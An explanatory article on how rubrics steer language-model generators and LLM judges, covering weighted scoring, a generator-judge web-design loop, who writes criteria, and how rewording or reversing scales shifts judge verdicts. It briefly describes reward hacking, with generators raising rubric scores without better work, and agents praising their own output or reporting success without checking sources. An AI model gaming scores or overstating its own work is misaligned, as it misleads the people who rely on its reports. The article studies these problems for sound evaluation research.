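# How evaluation rubrics shape what language models produce and how model judges score it

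## What a rubric does in a system that generates and grades work

A rubric is a written set of criteria, with a scale or weights, for grading a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays and lab reports. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement and apply it to language models, the programs that produce text, code and web pages on request. Many of the tasks people give these models have no answer key. A test suite can show whether software runs, but not whether a medical explanation is clear or a page is well designed. A rubric breaks such a judgement into smaller ones that a grader can make one at a time.

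The generator is the model that produces the work, and the judge is the language model that grades it. Papers on training often call the judge a verifier, and engineers tend to call it a grader or evaluator. The generator and judge may well be the same underlying model with different instructions. The designer is the person, team or model that chooses the rubric's criteria, their weights and their wording. A criterion is one requirement or quality in the rubric, and a verdict is whatever the judge returns.

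A judge can give its verdict in several forms. It may give a score. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge writes out its reasoning, then gives an answer a single score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. This is compact but doesn't show which of the three qualities fell short. The judge may instead choose between two pieces of work, which is often easier but doesn't show whether either is good. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used both forms, and also had the judge compare an answer with a reference answer before rating it. Or the judge may decide whether the work meets each criterion separately. Chen and colleagues call this kind of rubric atomic, because each criterion is a minimal yes-or-no proposition. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for criterion-by-criterion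 grading, adds ordered levels, unordered categories and a verdict for cases the judge cannot assess.

### From verdicts to a score

Once the judge has a verdict for each criterion, something has to combine them. The usual total, as Rao and Callison-Burch define it, is the sum of weight times verdict, divided by the sum of the positive weights:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (sum of the positive weights)

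Here w is a criterion's weight, which sets how much it counts, and v is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so meeting it lowers the score. Rao and Callison-Burch raise any result below 0 to 0 and lower any result above 1 to 1.

Suppose a town wants a web page for its swimming pool, and the rubric has three criteria: the page gives the opening hours (weight 3), gives the admission price (weight 2), and contains a dead link (weight −1). The generator's draft gives the hours, omits the price and contains a dead link. The numerator is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = 2 and the positive weights add up to 5, so the score is 0.4. Repairing the link would raise the score to 0.6, while adding the price instead would raise it to 0.8. A generator trying to maximize its score should therefore add the price first, only because the designer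 gave the price a weight of 2 and the dead link a weight of −1. If the designer had swapped the weights of hours and price, the same draft with the same verdicts would have scored 0.2.

Papers calculate rubric scores differently, which matters when comparing their results. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for each fault the work avoids and divide by the sum of the absolute values of all weights. The swimming-pool draft then scores 3 out of 6, or 0.5, instead of 0.4, even though the verdicts are the same. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, get the same effect by phrasing faults positively ("the response avoids misinformation").

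Verdicts can also be scores on a scale. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) gives the example of an answer that scores 4 and 2 on criteria weighted 10 and 5. The answer earns 50 of 60 possible units, loses 30 to penalties, and ends at 33.3 out of 100. A benchmark with many tasks also needs a rule for combining their scores. *LifeSearch* (2026), which tests research agents on everyday and work questions, computes the weighted share for each task and then takes a plain average, so a task with forty criteria counts as much as a task with ten.

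A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Designers who do not want that can set a minimum for each criterion. They can also replace the sum with what Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, in which the judge receives the whole rubric, with labels such as "Essential" and "Optional" on the criteria, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge then decides how much more "Essential" criteria count than "Optional" ones, without an explicit formula.

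### Three routes from the rubric to the work

A rubric can act as text in the judge's prompt, as text in the generator's prompt, or as a reward in training.

A rubric in the judge's prompt is an instruction like any other. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes rubrics as "prompted specifications" whose wording, formatting and required output can all affect the scores. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a tutorial for the commercial agent service of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows how much the wording can matter. In its example, one agent writes a brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars and another grades it. A judge told to check that the brief covers demand charges (what utilities bill for peak power use) can pass it after finding a paragraph on the subject. If the rubric instead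 requires a figure in dollars per kilowatt or a share of operating cost, the judge has to find that figure.

In that tutorial, only the judge reads the rubric, and the writer gets a list of seven topics. The judge passed the first draft on only five topics, partly because the draft took a charging company's net loss from a news article, but the rubric required the company's own annual or quarterly report to the US securities regulator. The writer then cited a press release that the company had filed with the regulator, which the judge also rejected. By the third pass, the writer had found the annual report. The rubric therefore changed the work through the judge's feedback, even though the writer never saw it. Nowicki and Bhat acknowledge that the lines between passing and failing were "decisions the rubric author made" and that the earlier versions would have satisfied the task without the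 rubric.

A rubric in the generator's prompt serves as instructions for the work. It can affect the output before a judge sees any of it, and its direct effect lasts as long as the text stays in the prompt. Nowicki and Bhat agree that a rubric helps a writer aim better, but they object to relying on it alone, because a writer that knows the criteria will report success whenever it believes it has succeeded and will not check a quotation against its source.

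A rubric used in training affects the answers a model writes afterwards, even when its users supply no rubric. Gunjal and colleagues started with about 20,000 medical prompts and about as many in science, each with its own rubric of 7 to 20 items. For each prompt, the generator wrote 16 answers without seeing the rubric. A judge graded the answers against the rubric, and a training algorithm then adjusted the generator's parameters to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training reinforces the judge's errors along with its sound verdicts, so the generator can learn to raise the score without improving what the score is meant to measure, a problem known as reward hacking. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) notes that developers also use rubric scores to rank candidate answers and keep the best as training data.

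The routes overlap in practice. Rubric-based training needs a judge with the rubric in its prompt, and a feedback loop can give the rubric to both the generator and the judge.

### A loop that designs web pages

In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran of the company's Labs team describes a loop of that last sort. He wanted Claude to produce better web pages. Without intervention, it settled on safe layouts that worked but were visually unremarkable. Having it review its own pages helped little, because agents tend to praise their own work even when a human would find it mediocre, and design has no objective test to correct for this. He therefore split the job between a generator and a separate judge. The judge was also a language model and inclined to be generous to the output of language models, but Rajasekaran found it far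 easier to make a separate judge sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

He wrote four criteria and put them in the prompts of both:

- *Design quality*: whether the page feels like a coherent whole, with colours, typography, layout and images combining into a distinct mood and identity.
- *Originality*: whether a human designer would recognise deliberate choices. Unmodified stock components fail, and so do telltale signs of machine authorship such as purple gradients over white cards.
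- *Craft*: technical execution, including the hierarchy of type sizes, consistent spacing, colour harmony and contrast.
- *Functionality*: whether users can understand the page, find the main actions and complete their tasks, looks aside.

Rajasekaran gave design quality and originality more weight than craft and functionality, though he describes the emphasis in words, without numbers. Claude already did well on craft and functionality, while its designs were "bland at best", so he put the weight where he wanted the model to improve. That is a sensible way to steer a generator, but it is less obviously a good way to measure a web page, because a visitor who cannot find the ticket office may care much more about functionality than about mood. Because the weights were chosen to address this model's weaknesses, the resulting score is not a general grade for the page.

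Rajasekaran calibrated the judge with sample designs that had already been graded, each with a detailed breakdown of its score. He reports that these examples aligned the judge's assessments with his own preferences and reduced score drift, the tendency of a judge's standard to shift from one round to the next. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk on the same loop, his Anthropic colleagues Prabaker and Wilson (2026) mention reference sites as well as short examples, and they also describe the aim as bringing the judge closer to the team's taste.

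In each run, the generator built a working page from a user's request. The judge opened the page in a browser, clicked through it and took screenshots, then scored each criterion and wrote a critique. The critique went back to the generator, whose instructions were to refine the design if the scores were going well and otherwise to try an entirely different look. Rajasekaran ran 5 to 15 rounds for each page, and a full run could take four hours. The scheme was inspired by generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, but Prabaker and Wilson make clear that it borrows only the division of roles. No model's parameters changed, so the rubric acted only as text in two prompts and through the judge's critiques.

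The rubric partly had the effect Rajasekaran intended. Scores generally rose over the rounds and then levelled off. In the most striking run, for a Dutch art museum, the generator had produced a polished, dark landing page by the ninth round, much as he expected. In the tenth, it discarded that page and built a 3D room with a checkered floor, pictures on the walls, and doorways for moving between galleries instead of scrolling.

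Other effects were unplanned. The criteria included phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality", and designs drifted towards a particular look. He took this as a sign that the language around the criteria had directly shaped the character of the output. None of the four criteria requires pages to resemble each other, and the one for originality would seem to reward differences. The "museum quality" phrase was presumably meant to set a high standard, but it appears to have also introduced a style.

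Even in the first round, before the judge had graded anything, Claude's pages were noticeably better than those it made without such prompting. Since there had been no feedback yet, the text in the generator's prompt must have caused the improvement. The comparison cannot show which part of the text was responsible, because the criteria, the vivid phrasing around them and the mere presence of detailed design instructions were all introduced together.

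Later pages tended to be better overall, and the generator tried more complicated designs as the rounds went on. But Rajasekaran regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run, even though the judge was calibrated to his preferences and the loop was built to raise the judge's scores. The account does not report how the judge scored those middle pages, so there are at least two explanations. The judge may have scored them higher too, in which case keeping the best-scoring page would have solved the problem. Or it may have scored the later ones higher, in which case the rubric and examples had failed to capture something he cared about.

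These observations come from one practitioner's report on his own project. He wrote the criteria, chose the examples, built the loop and decided which pages he preferred. He doesn't say how many runs produced converging designs or how often a middle version won. To learn what "museum quality" did, he would have had to run the same requests many times with and without the phrase, changing nothing else. He would also have had to remove the scored examples to learn their effect. He describes neither test for the design work. Rao and Callison-Burch have compared results with and without examples, but on chemistry exam answers. Prabaker and Wilson confirm how the loop was set up, but they are colleagues describing the same experiments, and when an audience member asked how the team compared different arrangements, the answer did not include a controlled procedure. The observations still deserve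 attention because Rajasekaran had no evident reason to invent a side effect that complicated his own method, and better pages before any feedback are hard to attribute to the judge.

Anthropic has since turned this arrangement into a product. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a feature that combines a rubric, a separate judge and rounds of revision, and reports that in testing it raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. The announcement doesn't show how much of that gain came from the wording of the rubric and how much from the extra rounds of checking. It also recommends the feature for work whose quality is subjective. For example, Every's writing tool Spiral has each draft scored against Every's editorial principles and the user's voice, and returns only the drafts that pass. For developers who don't have a rubric, Anthropic's documentation,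 *Define outcomes*, suggests choosing an example of good work, asking Claude to analyze what makes it good, and turning that analysis into criteria.

Rajasekaran's loop therefore leaves three questions open. The first is whether a rubric's wording steers the work beyond what its criteria require, as the museum phrase seemed to. The second is whether scored examples weaken that effect, by showing the judge what the words are supposed to mean, or strengthen it, by conveying the designer's taste a second time. The third is whose idea of quality the work has moved towards when its score goes up.

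## Choosing criteria and weights, and whose preferences they carry

A rubric reflects its designer's idea of quality. The designer decides which criteria to include and how much each should count. Someone also has to choose the designer. Any of these decisions can change which piece of work scores highest, even if the judge applies every criterion perfectly.

### What to include and what to leave out

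Some criteria come directly from the task. If a user asks for three reasons, a rubric that checks for three reasons reflects little of its author's taste. But many requirements go unstated. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges that use rubrics, gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which should include rest breaks and accessible routes although the request mentions neither. Most people would accept those two criteria. A rubric designer might also want historical depth, low prices or a good lunch stop. The request doesn't indicate whether these matter, so the designer decides based on their own idea of a good tour.

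Criteria also depend on what their author has seen. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compares human and model versions of sections from research papers. Model-written rubrics favoured the human version by a wider margin when the model drafting them could read that version, and this held under two judges. The human text may well have been better, but its particular features can easily become requirements once the rubric's author has read it. To avoid this, the *RubricBench* annotators wrote their criteria without seeing any answers.

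Hiding the answers does not remove every bias of this kind. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had a model explore the code as it stood before a software fix and then write a rubric for judging fixes. The model knew only the length of the fix that the project had accepted, and it was told to write criteria that any correct solution could meet. Yet among fixes that passed the tests, those resembling the accepted one scored higher, especially on criteria about which parts of the code to change. Presumably the model had guessed the conventional solution from the code and made parts of it compulsory.

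The wish for consistent scores also influences which criteria designers include. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three models judged research plans. They agreed fairly well on whether a plan handled all the criteria set for it, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.57 to 0.63. (Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.) Kappa was below 0.35 on whether the rationale was well justified and on whether the plan had overlooked flaws. A designer who drops these two criteria will get more consistent scores, but the rubric will no longer cover the plan's justification or its overlooked flaws.

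Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had two annotators draft each rubric independently. A senior reviewer then kept only what both agreed on, removing "subjective, ambiguous, or non-essential items". This makes the benchmark cleaner but hides cases where two competent people wanted different things. Less is lost if the contested criteria are minor. Rao and Callison-Burch found that two judges agreed least on "nice-to-have" criteria, with a kappa of 0.48, against 0.57 for supporting criteria and 0.53 for core ones.

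Leaving a criterion out gives it a weight of zero, and the score doesn't show the omission. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes a way to measure such gaps. Five expert personas list and weight the objectives that a task implies, then rate how well each criterion serves each objective. The method compares the share of weight each objective should have with the share it gets in the rubric. It also adds up the weight on criteria that serve only background or irrelevant objectives. This can reveal a lopsided rubric, but the list of objectives is itself a set of preferences. If all five personas overlook the price of the walking tour, the method won't detect that a rubric omits it.

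### How weights pick the winner

Suppose a judge scores two web pages out of 10 on the four criteria that Rajasekaran used.

| | Design | Originality | Craft | Function | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 9 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6.75 | 7.45 |
| Page B | 6 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 7.25 | 6.55 |

Given the same verdicts from the judge, page B wins with equal weights, and page A wins when design and originality count for more.

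Page A leads by 3 points each on design and originality, and page B leads by 4 on each of the other criteria. If w is the combined weight of design and originality, A's overall lead is 3w − 4(1 − w), or 7w − 4, so A wins when w is above 4/7, about 57%. Two designers who set w at 55% and 60% would pick different winners, even though they hold almost the same view of web design and agree on all eight scores.

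Equal weights are also a choice, because their effect depends on how the designer divides up the criteria. If the designer split function into "visitors can find the main actions" and "visitors can complete their tasks" and kept all the weights equal, function's share of the total would rise from 25% to 40%.

Weights can reverse the ranking of two candidates only if each scores higher on at least one criterion. If page A scored higher on all four criteria, it would win under any positive weights. So how much the weights matter depends on the work being scored as well as the rubric. A study of Korean school essays provides a real example to compare with this invented one.

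### The Korean essays

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) traced a large difference between the scores of model and student essays to individual criteria. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature graded 30 argumentative essays on 16 criteria worth a total of 100 points. School students wrote six of the essays. Four models (GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1) wrote the other 24 and were told to write at elementary, middle or high-school level. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' averaged 53.44.

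Two formal criteria accounted for 8.19 points of that gap, or 44.7%, with spelling and standard usage adding 4.72 points and a register suited to the genre adding 3.47. All 72 ratings of model essays gave the maximum for spelling, which was available to any essay with errors in fewer than 1% of its words, and 70 gave the maximum for register. These criteria could therefore hardly distinguish one model from another, though they could distinguish models from students. Complete paragraphs, sentence construction and sufficient evidence each added a little over 2 points to the models' lead.

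The students scored higher than the models on creative content (4.44 against 1.39 out of 10), natural Korean phrasing (3.89 against 2.71 out of 5) and creative expression (1.39 against 0.64 out of 10). But these were the qualities the readers disagreed on. Agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation for the average of the three readers, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.82 for the total score but only 0.41 for creative content, 0.23 for phrasing and 0.36 for creative expression. For phrasing, one reader gave every model a higher average than the students, while another gave the students an average of 4.17 and no model more than 0.83.

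The readers had also helped to design the rubric. They first guessed who had written a different set of essays, then learned the answers, discussed the features they had noticed and combined these with a framework from the National Institute of Korean Language. That framework gives expression 10 of its 45 points, while the new rubric gave it 50 of 100. The new rubric also added 20 points for creativity, including 10 that an essay either earned in full for creative content or did not earn at all. People who have just been looking for differences between students and models may well choose criteria that bring out those differences, although some of these criteria favoured the students.

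Even so, the weights alone do not explain the models' lead. Park and Han recalculated the totals with equal weight for all 16 criteria, and again with equal weight for content, organization and expression. The students came last both times. The four criteria on which the students averaged higher than the models carry 30 of the 100 points. Based on the published averages, those four would probably need to carry about two-thirds of the weight for the students to draw level. That weighting would be odd for argumentative essays, though it might suit a creative-writing prize.

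It may matter more that no criterion covers whether an essay suits its school level, even though the models had instructions to write for one. The models led by 24.75 points at elementary level and by 8.63 at high-school level. A model that convincingly imitated a young child, mistakes included, would have scored worse. These figures are rough because there were only two student essays at each level, and six essays are too few to show how students in general compare with models.

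### Rubrics by models and rubrics by people

Writing a rubric for every task by hand is slow, so developers often have a model do it. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses a typical method as its baseline. The model reads only the user's request, outlines what a strong answer would cover, lists likely failures, and then writes four to seven questions that a judge can answer one at a time.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested how well model judges predict human choices when they use their own rubrics and when they use human-written ones. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already picked the better one. Judges that wrote their own rubrics chose the human favourite about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Human-written rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. The researchers attribute this gap to the fact that models can check explicit instructions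 but miss the unstated requirements that people care about.

The benchmark deliberately includes misleading pairs, such as those in which the worse answer is at least 50% longer or has better formatting, so the gap between human and model criteria may be smaller on ordinary work. Accuracy is also measured against human preference, so the result shows that human criteria predict human choices much better than model criteria do, but it does not establish that they identify better answers.

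Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, made a similar comparison with medical questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark whose rubrics come from physicians. The model Qwen3-14B wrote its own rubrics for 300 questions, and a judge graded the same physician-written answers with both sets. The average score was 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics and −0.035 under the model's, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.33. One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit. The physicians wanted the answer to explain how the staff could stabilize her and arrange transport, and they deducted points for recommending manoeuvres she could not perform on herself. The model's criteria were vaguer, such as recommending a transfer and listing warning signs.

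Part of the difference, though, seems to come from a sign error. Five of the model's ten criteria for that question attach negative points to good behaviour. One, for example, gives −5 to an answer that "avoids" suggesting home management of complications. The judge adds the points for every criterion an answer meets, so an answer that met all ten would gain 17 points, lose 17 and score 0. Dhole and Agichtein do not report how often this happened, but it could account for much of the low average without any disagreement about medicine. When the model read physicians' rubrics for similar questions before writing its own, the average rose to 0.408 and the correlation to 0.48. The rubrics it wrote this way also contained more duplicates, such as a reward for advising a transfer and a penalty for failing to advise one, which gave a single idea extra weight.

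Rubrics written by people are not necessarily better than automated ones. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three ways of writing rubrics for research questions and checked the resulting scores against human judgements. Its automated method had a significantly higher win rate than both question-specific rubrics written by people and rubrics that a model wrote from general knowledge.

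A person can also choose from criteria that a model suggests. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built a tool for this called EvalGen. On product descriptions, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs with four checks, while a fully automatic tool caught 49% with nine. Both had the same rate of false alarms. On a second task, with medical data, the two tools caught the same share of bad outputs, but EvalGen used fewer checks. The automatic tool's checks for that task included one for neutral tone, which nobody had chosen in EvalGen.

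### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar and colleagues also watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, mostly on a task of extracting well-known people and organizations from tweets. The participants' criteria changed as they graded outputs, which the researchers called criteria drift. Some participants wanted new criteria when they saw a new kind of failure, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Another, unsure what to do about names taken from hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

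Participants could mean different things by the same criterion. All of them had a criterion against hashtags in the output, but one wanted the tool to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to return "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same automatic check, which looked for the hashtag character and so matched only the second person's grades.

A rubric written in advance records what its author wanted before seeing the work. A later revision may make explicit what the author cared about all along, or it may lower the standard to what the model can manage. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns could be either kind of revision. A study of nine people in sessions of about an hour cannot show which kind is more common.

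People do not necessarily grade better as they gain experience with the criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers over several rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not clearly more accurate. They merged some criteria by intuition and tended to judge credibility by the number of references, regardless of their quality.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured changes in judgement more directly. They had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart, with one idea appearing in both. The two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59. The relative importance of originality, clarity and other qualities did not change significantly, which suggests that people's weights may be steadier than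 their scores. But the experimenters supplied the eight dimensions, so participants could not add or redefine criteria as EvalGen's users did.

The same experiment shows how a change in raters' standards can look like improvement. Zhang, Wang and Chen tuned a model to the first ratings and let it select ideas for the second occasion. Ratings of the AI-generated ideas rose by 0.29 points out of 10, but the rating of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44. After correcting for each person's drift, the researchers found no gain. The confidence interval ran from −0.77 to 0.45, so the data are consistent with either a modest improvement or a decline.

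Some training methods now revise criteria on purpose. In *RARE* (2026), a model looks for criteria on which every answer to a question has received full marks. It then compares the answers and replaces those criteria with new ones based on real differences between the answers. Each new criterion keeps the maximum points of the one it replaces, so it carries a weight that somebody chose for a different criterion.

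Shan and Shao describe a related problem they call semantic drift, in which a criterion's wording stays the same but its meaning in practice shifts as the generator changes during training. "Factual accuracy," for example, may come to mean something different once most answers are correct. They propose detecting drift by comparing later scores with the initial ones, but they have not tested the idea.

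### When different authors write for the same task

No published study seems to have directly tested how much a rubric's author affects the rankings it produces. The most direct test would have several people independently write rubrics for one task, have a single judge apply them all to the same work, and compare the rankings. The closest evidence comes from model-written rubrics.

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), evaluators each wrote their own rubric, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.22 in the test with DeepSeek-R1 and 0.25 in the test with Qwen3-235B. The correlations rose by 0.32 and 0.45 when the evaluators received the same names for the dimensions of quality but no shared criteria. The paper interprets the low correlations as a sign of different but valid ways to evaluate. Poor rubrics would also produce low correlations. Because each evaluator both wrote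 and applied its rubric, the comparison cannot separate differences in the rubrics from differences in how the evaluators applied them.

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) separated writing a rubric from applying it by giving one model's rubric to several others. Judges using Llama's rubric agreed well on conversations, with intraclass correlations of 0.73 to 0.81, but the correlations were below 0.2 on biomedical summaries. The researchers suggest that each model has its own "evaluation dialect", which is internally coherent but not widely shared. On the conversations, though, the models' scores changed less between prompts when the models used human rubrics than their own. This experiment also concerns how judges read a rubric more than how rubric writers differ.

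Gerek and colleagues had their model write rubrics for the same task repeatedly. Because each new rubric may pick out different requirements, they compare raw scores only within a rubric, and across rubrics they compare only how the fixes rank. If one model's rubrics can differ this much, rubrics from people with different priorities presumably could too, but nobody appears to have measured how often the winner would change.

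### Preference and quality

On one view, a rubric exists to express a preference, so a publisher that wants short sentences does not have to prove that they are better. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this view to training in *Open Rubric System*. They object to the usual reward model, which learns from human choices and returns one number, because nobody can see which qualities it has learned to reward. In their system, experts write an initial set of principles. A model proposes additions, deletions and changes, and the system keeps the versions whose verdicts best match about 2,000 human choices. Experts can then adjust the principles for a particular field without retraining the judge, and anyone who dislikes the results can identify the principle they would change.

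On this view, the reversal between pages A and B is not a flaw, because the two owners wanted different pages and their weights reflected that. But the approach has a limit. In Jia and colleagues' own system, the people who made the 2,000 choices also influenced the principles, and their reasons do not appear in the text.

The opposing view is that if other reasonable choices would have changed the order of the models, whoever publishes the scores owes readers evidence that they reflect more than the designer's taste. Someone who reads that one model scored 76 and another 68 will probably conclude that the first writes better, but that reader did not choose the weights and may never see them. Park and Han are careful to say that their total reflects what the rubric rewards, and they do not claim that the models' essays are stronger in every respect.

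To support a broader claim, Gerek and colleagues define the target as the requirements that a maintainer who knows the project would set, then check the scores against software tests. For a typical task, a fix that passed the tests outscored one that failed about 83% of the time. They claim to have validated only the ordering of the scores, not their size.

The disagreement depends on what someone claims a score means. "Page A fits our brief better" is a claim about the owner's wishes, and the owner has the authority to set the weights. The claim can still be false. Rajasekaran sometimes preferred a page from the middle of a run to the final one, and criteria drift suggests that people may not know what they want until they see some work. The owner therefore needs to check the scores against their own opinion of finished pages.

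The claim "Page A is the better page" is addressed to people who did not write the rubric and over whom its owner has no authority. To support that claim, A should at least stay ahead under other weights that a reasonable designer might choose, but it does not when the weights are equal. The Korean models' lead survives the reweightings that Park and Han tried, so it is not just an accident of the weights, but it still depends on the 16 criteria in the rubric.

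## How the wording of a rubric changes a judge's verdict

Two designers who agree on every criterion and weight will probably still word their rubrics differently. One might number the levels from 1 for poor to 5 for excellent, while the other lists the best level first. One might tell the judge to be strict. Neither means to change what counts as good work, so a judge that followed only the rubric's meaning would give both designers the same verdicts. Rajasekaran's "museum quality" phrase seemed to steer a generator beyond what his criteria required. To test whether wording also affects judges, researchers reword a rubric while keeping the intended criteria and the work being judged fixed.

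A model judge can give the same work different scores even when its prompt has not changed and it is set to choose the most likely word each time. So in these experiments, a score that changes after the rubric is reworded may have changed because of this noise alone.

### Reversing the numbers on the scale

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, measured the effect of wording against this noise. They took rubrics that ran from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) and reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, without changing the definitions of the levels. To compare the results, they subtracted each reversed score from 6, or from 11 on a ten-point scale.

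Suppose a judge considers an answer good, the second-best level. It should give a 4 under the ordinary rubric and a 2 under the reversed one, and 6 − 2 = 4, so the two scores match. If it still gives a 4 under the reversed rubric, that score maps back to 2, and the same answer has gone from good to poor. (Reversing the meaning of a criterion is a different test, because a sound judge should then change its verdict.)

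The researchers also ran the ordinary rubric a second time to see how often the judge matched its own scores when nothing had changed. They then calculated a reversal deficit:

deficit = (share of scores that match in two ordinary runs) − (share that match between an ordinary and a reversed run)

On a benchmark of news summaries, reversing the rubric's numbers affected Gemma-4-31B's scores more than GPT-5.4's. When the rubric stayed the same, Gemma matched 97.7% of its scores and GPT-5.4 matched 86.2%. After the reversal, Gemma matched 80.8% and GPT-5.4 matched 81.9%. The deficit, or drop in the match rate, was 0.169 for Gemma and 0.042 for GPT-5.4. The reversal accounted for most of the changes in Gemma's scores, while most of GPT-5.4's were within its usual noise.

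Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks, giving 35 combinations. The deficit was positive in 34 combinations and zero in one. It exceeded 0.02, which they treat as the smallest difference of practical interest, in 30 combinations, and the confidence interval excluded zero in 25 of those 30.

| Benchmark | What the judge scores | Smallest deficit | Largest deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
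| SummEval | News summaries, 1–5 | 0.027 (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.249 (GPT-4o-mini) |
| BiGGen-Bench | Varied tasks, each with its own rubric, 1–5 | 0.008 (GPT-5-mini) | 0.242 (GPT-4o-mini) |
| MT-Bench | Conversations, 1–10 | 0.067 (GPT-5-mini) | 0.333 (Gemma-4-31B) |
| JudgeBench | Correctness of answers, 1–5 | 0.000 (GPT-5.4) | 0.161 (GPT-4o-mini) |
| RewardBench | Helpfulness and safety, 1–5 | 0.017 (GPT-5.4) | 0.222 (Gemma-4-31B) |

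Deficits can be compared only within a benchmark, because exact matches are harder to achieve on a scale with more levels. A larger model was not necessarily steadier, as the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had larger deficits than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

The unusual "1 = excellent" scale made GPT-4o-mini's scores somewhat more erratic, but not nearly enough to explain how much they differed from its scores on the ordinary scale. Kim and colleagues compared repeated runs on some of the news summaries. Two ordinary runs matched on 90.2% of scores and two reversed runs on 86.6%, but an ordinary and a reversed run matched on only 65.0%.

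The effect also varied by criterion. On the news summaries, six of the seven judges were least affected when they scored consistency, which means checking a summary's claims against the article. They were most affected when they scored coherence or relevance, which call for a more general judgement. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge relies less on the numbers when it has something definite to check. Safety is a counterexample, since it was among the most affected qualities on BiGGen-Bench despite fairly explicit criteria.

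Reversing the scale affected rankings of whole systems less than individual scores. If reversal lowers every system's scores by a similar amount, the order stays the same. On the news summaries, reversal reduced the agreement between rankings (where 1 means identical) by at most 0.085 beyond the effect of noise. On BiGGen-Bench, which compares only four systems, reversal changed the top-ranked system for two of the seven judges.

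The proposed remedy is to score each item once in the ordinary direction and once in reverse, then average the results. Compared with a single ordinary run, this brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations and raised accuracy in 17 of 21 cases on benchmarks that ask which of two answers is better. But averaging any two runs can reduce noise and break ties. When Kim and colleagues compared the mixed average with the average of two ordinary runs and the average of two reversed runs, it did not clearly beat both in any of 20 settings.

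For Gemma on RewardBench, averaging one ordinary run with one reversed run was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than averaging two ordinary runs, but only 0.19 points more accurate than averaging two reversed runs. Most of the gain came from using the reversed scale, so the conventional direction is not always the better one. Averaging both directions means the designer doesn't have to choose between them, but it requires scoring each item twice and cancels the bias only if the two directions err by equal and opposite amounts.

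### The order and labels of the levels

Reordering or relabelling a scale can also change a judge's scores, even when each level keeps its meaning. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the five levels from worst to best, from best to worst or in random order. In other runs they replaced the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals. Depending on the change and the benchmark, GPT-4o gave a different score to between 16% and 28% of the answers. Qwen3-8B changed up to 46% of its scores, and the larger Qwen3-32B changed 52% in one test with Roman numerals. The changes were mostly small, and GPT-4o's scores moved by 0.16 to 0.34 points on average.

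These figures probably overstate the effect, because Li and colleagues compared each altered prompt with a single run of the original, and some scores would have changed even if the prompt had not. In the scale-reversal study, the share of scores that matched across two identical runs ranged from 64% to 98%, though most of the judges were different from those Li and colleagues used.

Changing the order of a rubric's score levels can improve a judge's scores. Listing the best level first raised the correlation with human scores for all five judges on BiGGen-Bench, but for only three on FLASK, another benchmark with human scores. Li and colleagues advise against random order because it often reduced accuracy, but GPT-4o's correlation on BiGGen-Bench was highest with random order, at 0.595 compared with 0.567 for the usual order.

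Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) explain such effects in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* by comparing choosing a rubric score to answering a multiple-choice question. A judge may favour an option because of its place in the list. To test this, they presented each five-point rubric in ten orders, so that every score appeared twice in each position. A judge without position bias would pick each position 20% of the time.

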